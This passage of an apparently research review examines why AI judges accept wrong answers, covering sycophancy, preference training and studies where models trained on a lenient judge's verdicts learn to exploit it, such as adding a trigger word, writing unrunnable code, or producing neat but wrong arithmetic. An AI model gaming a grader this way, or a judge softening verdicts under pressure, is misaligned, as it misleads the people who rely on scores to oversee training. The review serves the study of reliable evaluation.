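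Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless remained strict, rejecting almost a third of the correct answers. It still accepted more wrong answers (about 400) than it rejected correct ones (about 280), because wrong answers were so common. With the retrieved material, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so its grades produced a score of 20.8%, which was almost exactly right even though it had rejected a third of the correct answers.

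The retrieved material made Qwen3-8B much stricter but only slightly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It helped little because a few passages aren't enough to confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers.

The direction of Claude Opus 5.5's errors also depended on where the answer came from. Without the key, it accepted 6% to 11% of the wrong answers based on literature searches alone, but 46.6% of those that used the database. It was clearly lenient on the database answers, scoring that system at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%, which implies that it rejected only about 16% of the system's correct answers. Some of the database queries had computed a mean where the question asked for a median, or had mixed up two families of materials, and such mistakes don't show in the final sentence. When the judge could read the queries and their results, it caught some of these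 errors, and its false-acceptance rate fell to 26.0%. With the key, the rate was 0.8%.

Claude Opus 5.5 had similar trouble with questions about a single paper, accepting 35.0% of wrong answers without the answer key and 30.0% with the retrieved passages. A paper on solar cells often reports efficiencies for several devices, including controls, so an answer can quote a real figure for the wrong device.

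The two smaller judges were most lenient towards the system that answered from memory, which was correct only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%, and both ranked it first of the six systems. Qwen3-14B had written these answers, and Qwen3-8B belongs to the same family, so both judges may be prone to the same errors. The test had no judges of similar size from another family, so it can't show whether the cause was these shared errors or a general tendency to accept fluent answers.

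### Ratings without a reference

Judges that give scores rather than verdicts also tend to be generous when they have no reference answer. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges separately rate a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. Some judges gave even the rejected responses an average score between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

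Scores this close together produce many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the better response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, the same score in 42.5% and a lower score in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1% of pairs, but the better response then got the lower score in 11.7%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

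This is weaker evidence of leniency than a false-acceptance rate, because a rejected response is only the worse of two and may still deserve a 7. The study also never added a reference answer, so it doesn't show that the lack of one caused the high scores.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge may also ignore the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct references in four sets of questions with false ones. For example, they changed the reference for a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. Since the judge's task is to grade against the reference, it should pass an answer naming Bing Russell and fail one naming Shere Khan.

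Many of the 13 judges did not reliably accept answers that matched an incorrect reference. When unrelated names or facts served as the references for questions from Natural Questions, GPT-4o accepted only 26.8% of the answers that matched them, while GPT-5 accepted 98.7%. Reasoning models were generally much more reliable. Qwen-3-30B accepted 50.6% of these answers, and the version trained to reason before responding accepted 98.2%. Explicitly instructing GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 37 points to 23.

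Most of GPT-4o's mistakes here were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. They count as harsh errors only because the test treats that reference as correct, and a person who wanted true answers would welcome them. The same behavior is a problem when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, or when a test deliberately uses fictional facts.

Leniency would come from the opposite conflict, in which the reference is true and the answer repeats the judge's own false belief. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested judges on questions where a judge's own answer differed from the true reference. Each judge graded with the true reference and with its own answer as the reference. On Natural Questions, accuracy was almost the same either way. The judges evidently followed a true reference about as well as one they agreed with, which fits the large gains that Krumdick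 and colleagues saw on unsolved questions. However, some of the disagreements were slight. For example, GPT-4o had answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism". A judge may also give up a guess more readily than a firm belief.

### When the reference is one good answer among many

A correct reference can still mislead a judge if other answers are equally good. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 632 news-summary sentences for errors, and about half contained one. They varied whether the judge saw the original article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither. This report describes the paper's "false positives", correct sentences that the judge flagged, as rejections.

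| Shown to the judge | Wrong sentences accepted | Correct sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 7% | 80% |
| article | 16% | 31% |
| reference summary | about 5% | 85% |
| article and reference summary | 7% | 70% |

The reference summary did not help on its own, and it removed most of the benefit of the article. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a judge that treats the reference as the standard will reject a true sentence about something the reference leaves out. On quiz-like questions with one correct answer each, the reference answer helped as expected. The average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong answers rose from 64.5% with neither source to 85.2% with background information and 91.9% with the reference answer.

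The first row of the table also shows that judges don't always become more lenient when they lack information. Without the article, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected four-fifths of the correct sentences, and it became more lenient when given the article. The procedure probably contributed to this, because the prompt listed types of error to look for and a sentence counted as rejected if any of three runs flagged it. When a judge can't check a claim, its response may depend on whether the prompt asks it to find faults or to give a verdict.

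### Leniency that a reference does not remove

Missing knowledge is one cause of lenient errors. Withholding the answer key raised the false-acceptance rate of all three judges in the solar-cell study, and many of the wrong answers they accepted were plausible ones they couldn't check. But missing knowledge also causes harsh errors, and it doesn't determine which kind is more common.

Not having the correct answer cannot explain all the leniency, because some judges tend to be lenient even when they have it. This was true of most of the trivia judges that Thakur and colleagues tested, and of Qwen3-8B when it graded the solar-cell answers with the answer key.

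The table shows results from *Judging Against the Reference* on SciQ, a set of science questions, using the original, correct references. It covers wrong answers that were unrelated to the question and plausible ones that GPT-5 had invented.

| Judge | Unrelated wrong answers accepted | Plausible wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 53.5% | 0.1% |
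| Qwen-2.5-72B | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 2.6% | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers and almost never rejected a correct one. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain these errors, because the judge could see the correct answer and the researchers had kept only false answers that none of the 13 judges endorsed when asked about them directly. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B avoided nearly all of these errors, which suggests that the ordinary version did not compare the answer with the reference carefully enough. Some of the false answers may also be partly defensible, such as one that describes Iceland as a series of glaciers when the reference answer is volcanoes.

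Stronger judges can be lenient when the reference doesn't determine the verdict. GPT-5.2 Pro had a rubric for the university proofs but may still have been unable to find their flaws. On the school exams in *RealMath-Eval*, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes deducted too few points for errors it had itself described, so an inability to find flaws can't explain that leniency.

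## Experiments on sycophancy and chat training as causes

Missing knowledge accounts for only part of judges' leniency. There are four main explanations for the rest, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Verdicts soften when the author or a user is present, or has expressed a view of the answer |
| A habit of saying yes | Leniency turns into harshness when "yes" means that the answer is wrong |
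| Errors go unnoticed | The judge's critique leaves out the error, and pointing it out changes the verdict |
| Errors count for too little | The critique names the error, and a stricter rule changes the verdict |

A judge that doesn't notice errors has low sensitivity. The other three explanations involve a low threshold for accepting answers. Sycophancy and a habit of saying yes are possible reasons for a low threshold, while the last explanation describes a low threshold without giving a reason. So a judge that names an error and accepts the answer anyway has noticed the error, but it could still be sycophantic.

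*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes judgment errors, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from judgment biases, where something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict. Sycophancy is one of the paper's 12 biases, but in a narrow sense. In the paper's example, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the judge prefers the answer that agrees with the user to the one that corrects them. Trivia questions and proof problems don't normally include a user's opinion. Gonzalez and colleagues used the term "Sycophancy Trap" for a preference for technical-looking proofs, which is closer to a different bias on the list, the preference for attractive formatting.

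### Sycophancy and preference training

To make a chat model, developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training often follows. People or other models pick the better of two answers, and the training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. If raters tend to pick answers that agree with them, this stage could teach a model to agree.

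*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, summarizes earlier research on this idea. Perez and colleagues systematically identified sycophancy in 2022. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues linked it to human preference data that rewards giving in, and Laban and colleagues found that asking "Are you sure?" just once lowered models' accuracy by 5% to 25%.

Later work supports the idea that users reward sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models sided with the poster, on average, in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In two experiments, 1,604 participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than critical ones. Training on such ratings would favour sycophancy. But these participants were reading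 about their own conduct, or imagining that they were, whereas someone who asks for an answer to be graded usually has no stake in a high grade.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of three small chat models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They gave the models four-choice science questions and added a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the result around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads, components that move information between words, carried the opinion. Switching off these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. When the user instead asked "Are you sure?", the effect came through different heads.

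When the prompt stated no opinion, the first set of heads carried little information about any answer, which suggests that this kind of sycophancy needs a cue in the prompt. But a grading prompt always contains a proposed answer, and the heads responded to a user's proposed answer regardless of how the user phrased it. If they respond the same way to an answer submitted for grading, some of the leniency in ordinary grading could come from the same mechanism.

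### Rebuttals, audiences and pressure

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how models respond to a conflicting answer in conversation and in grading. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. In one condition, the model received the conflicting answer and its reasoning as a user's reply. In the other, it saw both answers in a single prompt and chose the more accurate one.

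Seven of the eight models switched to the rival answer more often when a user gave it as a reply than when they compared the two answers side by side, although the difference for DeepSeek V3 was not statistically significant. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one 43% of the time in side-by-side comparisons and 80% when replying to a user. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 13% and 24%.

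Kim and Khashabi also tried replies without reasoning. The table gives averages over the eight models, and d′ and c are calculated from those averages. A negative c means that the models accepted the rival answer readily.

| How the model received the rival answer | Wrong rival accepted | Correct rival accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 31% | 56% | 0.6 | +0.2 |
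| User's reply, with reasoning | 45% | 66% | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| User's reply, formal request to assess the bare answer | 16% | 32% | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| User's reply, "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% | 0.8 | −1.1 |

The presentation changed the threshold much more than it changed sensitivity. Both replies in the last two rows gave the model only the rival answer, but the blunt version succeeded about three and a half times as often. Some of this difference may not be deference, since a model could take "The answer should be C" as an instruction.

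Models can also withhold criticism from the person they are assessing. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Each model first commented on the narrator's conduct as if the narrator were a third person, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. The replies left out between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgments in the first comments.

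Shifts towards criticism were rare. Claude never made one, but it had approved of only 12 of the 200 narrators and so had few chances. Information about the user's recent mood made Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies sycophantic 17 to 25 percentage points more often.

Besides the difference in audience, only the first prompt included a request for an evaluation. The second contained just the post, so a model may have left out its criticism because nobody had asked for it. Without a correct verdict, the comparison also couldn't show which response was more accurate. In any case, ordinary grading resembles the detached condition, in which the models found fault with 58% to 94% of the narrators.

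A judge can become more lenient even when no user is present. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (*Context Over Content*, 2026) had three judges label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some conditions, they told the judge that the evaluated model would be retrained or permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high. For ambiguous responses to harmful requests from one benchmark, the share that the judges flagged as unsafe fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, amounts to about 15 responses. That judge's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so a person reading it would not have noticed the effect.

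Gupta and colleagues report lenient shifts in 58 of 72 comparisons, but that count includes comparisons with no change. The cause of the shifts is also uncertain. The largest drop occurred when the judge was told about release to millions of users, which should have made it more careful. None of the four conditions added an irrelevant sentence as a control, so any extra sentence might have had a similar effect.

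*Jagged Judges* tested what happens when someone disputes a verdict. Nine models judged borderline cases in 14 tasks, which included spotting unsafe responses and AI-written text. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the prompt, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts. Repeated claims that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 25% to 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. Another model, which adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, changed 62% to 91% of verdicts.

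Under scripted pressure, between 56% and 63% of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, compared with 70% under the adaptive persuader. The paper concludes that sycophancy overpowers accurate reassessment. But a judge that is mostly right at first has more right verdicts than wrong ones to change. If the judges were initially right on more than 63% of the cases, scripted pressure changed their wrong verdicts at a higher rate than their right ones. Accuracy would still have fallen, but the judges would have kept some ability to tell when a challenge was justified.

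Under pressure, the judges' yes-or-no verdicts more often moved towards the stricter side, such as "unsafe" or "toxic", while their ratings from 1 to 5 more often moved towards the lenient side. A judge that gives in will move towards whatever the challenger wants, whether acceptance or rejection.

These experiments show that added cues can sway a judge, but not that sycophancy causes leniency in ordinary grading. In the tests on trivia, programming feedback and proofs, many of the judges were lenient even though no user disputed the verdict and no author was waiting for a reply. Because the experiments measure only how much an added cue changes a verdict, they can't explain why judges are lenient without one.

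Most judges grade once and, as *Jagged Judges* notes, probably never receive any pushback. The results matter more when the judge faces someone with a stake in the decision, such as a student who asks a chatbot to mark their essay or a person who appeals an automated moderation decision.

### Leaning towards "no" and towards rejection

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it on classification questions about legal texts. A neutral question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions proposed the first label and asked whether the model agreed or disagreed. Braun found that the models tended to answer "no" in English, whether that meant agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

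The published counts for the 3,394 English questions better fit a somewhat different interpretation. The table shows how often each model rejected the first label. When asked whether it disagreed, a model had to answer "yes" to reject the label.

| Model | Neutral question | "Do you agree?" | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 58% | 78% |
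| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 58% | 57% |

Four of the five models rejected the label more often when asked whether they disagreed with it than when asked whether they agreed, and GPT-4o's rate barely changed. A simple preference for "no" would have had the opposite effect, because answering "no" to the "disagree" question means accepting the label. Braun reached a different conclusion, but did so by comparing the number of "no" answers to that question, which mean accepting the first label, with how often the model chose the second label in the neutral version.

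More consistently, models rejected a label more often when the question proposed it. A general habit of saying yes would have led to fewer rejections on the "agree" question. It could explain some of the further rise in rejections on the "disagree" question, although smaller models may also have overlooked the "dis" in "disagree". Many of the additional rejections were correct, so the counts don't show that the models rejected too many labels. The results may not apply to grading, because the experiment used only legal texts and the models had to answer in one word.

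A second experiment found that models leaned towards rejection in a task much closer to grading. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria and a set of customer reviews. Each recommendation was either right or broke one criterion, and when it broke one, the models could always see a review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the trace, which is the recommending assistant's account of its own work. It ranged from nothing to a long list of checks that included a false claim to have verified the broken criterion.

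The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations at every level of detail. But they wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones without a trace and 60% with the most detailed trace. Sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 2.4 to 2.7), while c rose from +0.9 to +1.6, with positive values meaning strict. (The paper treats "reject" as the positive verdict, so its signs for c are reversed.)

The effect depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the fullest one, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models changed by only 8 and 11 points. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the judges gave that as the reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Naming the restaurants removed this complaint, but three of the models still rejected more good recommendations as the trace grew longer.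 In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the judge counted a criterion as failed when no review confirmed it.

These results don't fit the explanation that judges habitually say yes or defer to the assistant. They also conflict with the results of Cai and colleagues' image experiment, in which a plausible justification made judges accept more answers. The instructions may explain the difference. Chen, Zheng and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and asked them to verify its claims, so a longer trace gave them more to check. Their experiment doesn't show how a long trace affects judges when the disproving evidence is missing.

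The wording of a judge's rubric can also change how serious a fault must be before the judge rejects an answer. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rubric with a lenient one and found that four judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". This supports the explanation that judges give errors too little weight, but it doesn't explain why judges are often lenient without such instructions.

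### Base models and their chat versions

Sycophancy could still contribute to ordinary leniency if preference training makes a model less critical in general, even when there is no user to please. If so, base models should be less lenient judges than the chat models made from them. A direct test would give both versions the same human-labelled answers to judge and compare their two error rates, but a literature search found no study that does this.

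One obstacle is that many base models can't follow grading instructions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models of the same size at scoring texts against a rubric. The base models could not do the task, so the paper does not treat the differences as effects of post-training. Graded examples in the prompt might help a base model, but they could also change its threshold for accepting an answer. Thakur and colleagues' trivia study compared four base models with their chat versions, but only at answering questions, not at judging answers.

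The closest evidence comes from *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compared six base models with their post-trained versions on other kinds of judgment. The models, which had 4 to 12 billion parameters, judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text and whether English statements were true. Laubrock read each verdict from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers, which also works for base models.

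The table shows d′ for the same prompt before and after post-training. The authorship figures are averages over chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. A negative value means the model ranked the texts the wrong way round, and 4.5 is the highest value the test could measure.

| Model | Authorship, before → after | Varied facts, before → after | Negated statements, before → after |
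|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → −0.5 | 0.8 → 1.5 | 0.1 → 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.2 → −0.6 | 1.9 → 1.8 | 4.5 → 4.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.1 → −0.2 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 0.8 → 3.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.1 → −0.3 | 1.4 → 1.7 | −0.9 → 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.6 → 1.3 | 4.5 → 3.8 |

Post-training made authorship judgments worse by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). It mostly helped or made little difference when models judged whether statements were true, a task that resembles grading more closely. On negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", it greatly improved four models that had done badly. The two Gemma base models gave most of their probability to words other than "true" and "false", so their figures are less certain.

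Laubrock also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. The probes distinguished true negated statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, including those that answered badly. A wrong verdict therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information needed for the right one. A judge that accepts a wrong answer may also have the information needed to reject it, which would make it harder to separate errors the judge misses from errors it penalizes too little.

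For three of the base models, the developers had released versions from each stage of post-training. In these models, most of the drop in d′ for authorship judgments occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. This is evidence that preference training does not cause every change in a chat model's judgment, but it is not direct evidence about leniency, because d′ does not depend on the threshold.

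Another test did bear on the threshold. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. By Bayes' rule, this change should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The base models moved by only 6% to 51% of the correct amount. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, partly because post-training made their probabilities more extreme in general. A chat model told that most answers are correct might therefore grade much too leniently, although nobody has shown this.

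The content of the training data may matter more than chat training itself. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of who had written a news article. On the newspaper articles in the main test, d′ was 2.2 with correct labels and −0.1 with random ones. On short chat messages, however, training with correct labels lowered d′ to −0.6, because the signs of AI writing in news differ from those in chat.

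OLMo 2's original fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, and Laubrock's search found none about authorship. This fits the improvement in judging truth and the decline in judging authorship. By analogy, post-training on data with generous grades might make a judge lenient, whether or not it also taught the model to please users.

Differences between chat models also suggest that the details of training matter. On the near-unanimous answers in the comparison by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, GPT-5.6 Terra, gpt-oss 120b and GPT-5.5 made only harsh errors, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient. All four are post-trained, so post-training doesn't push every judge in the same direction. How much a model reasoned before answering did not affect its leniency.

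Chat training could also cause lenient errors by changing the answers that judges grade. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small models through post-training and measured how easily a rater could tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the justifications. On grade-school maths problems, telling them apart became harder after preference training, mainly because the justifications for wrong answers looked more convincing. A judge that kept the same cut-off for accepting answers would then accept more wrong ones, even if its own training had not made it more lenient.

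## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a lenient judge

Training can make wrong answers more convincing, and the risk is most direct when a judge's verdict is the reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A harsh error withholds reward from a good answer, whereas a lenient error rewards a bad one, so the model produces more answers like it and the judge accepts those too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) draw the same distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

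Whether a judge's errors are lenient or harsh matters much less if they are random. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain that random errors shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers by a factor of Youden's J, which counts both kinds of error equally. Learning slows down but usually continues. In one coding experiment they review, lenient errors still did slightly more damage. With J at 0.3 in both cases, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were lenient and 16.0 when most were harsh, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

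The difference is much larger when the model can learn what triggers an error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, took a program that checks sums correctly and added one flaw at a time. One flaw made the program reject every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving. Another flaw made the program accept any answer close enough to the true sum. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, and learning stalled because almost all answers earned the same reward.

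A third flawed checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a flawless checker. When it was "python", the model began writing code it could not run and guessing the result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The checker's starting error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true sum is a smaller flaw than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

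Training doesn't amplify every error a lenient judge makes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained small models on programming tasks whose tests pass some wrong programs. They report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new tasks. Each fault belonged to a particular task, so there was no general trick to learn. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that training first amplifies the error with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produces such an answer, and how often the judge accepts it. In their main experiments, errors were amplified only on hard questions, where an accepted wrong answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

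### A model that grades its own arithmetic

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on the verdicts they gave to their own answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. Zhou also tracked the model's true accuracy on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key that played no part in the training.

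Zhou also turned off the model's reasoning mode and asked for only a final answer and a brief trace. This kept accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers the judge could accept.

For the model with 4 billion parameters, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% during training, while the model's true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The study's headline result is the final 74-point gap between the two, of which 51 points existed before training.

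A change in the judge can't explain the rise, because on a subset of 128 questions, the original, untrained model accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after it. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. On the full test, the judge accepted about 96% of correct answers throughout while accepting more wrong ones, so its d′ fell from about 1.4 to 0.5.

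As a control, Zhou repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 1 point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. Because this short training raised accuracy by only 3 points even with perfect grading, the flat accuracy under the judge's reward is weak evidence of harm.

### Other judges accept the same errors

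Zhou then had other models judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Correct answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
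| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Panel of three | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

Even in the mildest of the three training runs, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, more than the 47% expected if its three judges erred independently. It also rejected more than a third of the correct answers in that run. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

Using the panel as the reward did not help either. True accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%.

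### Why the gap has a ceiling

The inflation of a score equals the lenient errors minus the harsh errors, each as a share of all answers. This limits how far the pass rate can exceed accuracy:

gap ≤ 1 − accuracy

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. It reaches that ceiling when the judge accepts everything, because accepting wrong answers widens the gap and rejecting correct ones narrows it. At 20.9% accuracy, the ceiling was 79 points and the observed gap was 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 83.6%, the ceiling was 16 points and the gap was 9.

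In this form the bound is simple arithmetic, because no pass rate can exceed 100%, though Zhou calls it falsifiable. It limits how much training can inflate the pass rate but doesn't predict the actual inflation. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and training inflated its pass rate less.

### Committing to an answer first

One attempted remedy was to tell the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before any comparison and accept the candidate's answer only if the two matched. The false-acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate's answer the whole time.

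Under this rule, a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If its own answer does not depend on the candidate's, then

false-acceptance rate = chance that the judge reaches the same wrong answer ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so the ceiling is 7%. The rate could be even lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. Since 71.9% is far above the ceiling, Zhou concludes that the candidate's answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

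Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge room to calculate, rather than from the order of the steps. The standard judging prompt asked only for two scores and an explanation. When the judge committed to an answer first, it must have worked the problem out, because its answers were right 97% of the time. With its reasoning suppressed, the same model was right on about 30% of these questions. The sample was also small, with about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. But a larger test supports the result. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the candidate's answers, it again accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

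Using this blind version as the training reward also stopped the inflation. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the trained model's arithmetic accuracy stayed flat.

Having a judge commit to its own solution before grading helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, let a judge pick the best one, and ran hidden tests on it. When the same small model was the judge, the gap between its approval and the test results grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16, even though no model was trained. Committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 points to 23 when Qwen3-8B was the judge. With Qwen3-1.7B, it raised the gap from 59 to 64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

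### Strict and lenient wording

Three judges graded the same 1,920 programs under a strict and a lenient instruction. The table shows the gap, in points, between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate when the judge chose among 16 programs. The gap is negative when the approval rate was lower.

| Judge | Strict wording | Lenient wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −10.6 | +72.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | −9.4 | +15.5 |
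| Gemma-3-12B | +52.2 | +63.7 |

In a related test on single programs, Llama accepted none of the wrong programs under the strict wording, but only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced wording, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. Llama could hardly tell correct programs from wrong ones under either wording. Strict wording is not a reliable fix, since Gemma's gap remained above 50 points and the arithmetic judge's prompt had described the judge as a "strict educational grader" from the start.

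The study is limited because it trained no model with more than 14 billion parameters and its largest gaps depended on suppressed reasoning. When Gemma-3-12B was both the trained model and the judge, training inflated the judge's verdicts in only three of five runs. The commit-first rule works best when each question has one checkable answer, so it is less suited to essays and research plans.

### A separate test with written-out solutions

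In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) removed one of these limits by letting the models write out their solutions to GSM8K problems. The trained models were even smaller, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges saw each solution but no reference answer. The table covers the smaller model over 150 training steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
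| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Stronger judges limited the damage but did not prevent it. Even the 7B judge accepted a solution in which the larger model correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Rewarding true correctness raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller model no clear gain, so the judges' errors don't explain why the smaller model failed to improve. They do seem to have caused its collapse, because its accuracy held at about 32% when true correctness was rewarded.

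The collapse also shows that Zhou's bound can fail, because it is calculated from accuracy before training, which is assumed not to fall. For the OLMo judge, that would give a ceiling of 67 points, but the gap reached 98. The bound holds only when it is calculated from the model's current accuracy.

### Disagreement between judges that apply a rubric

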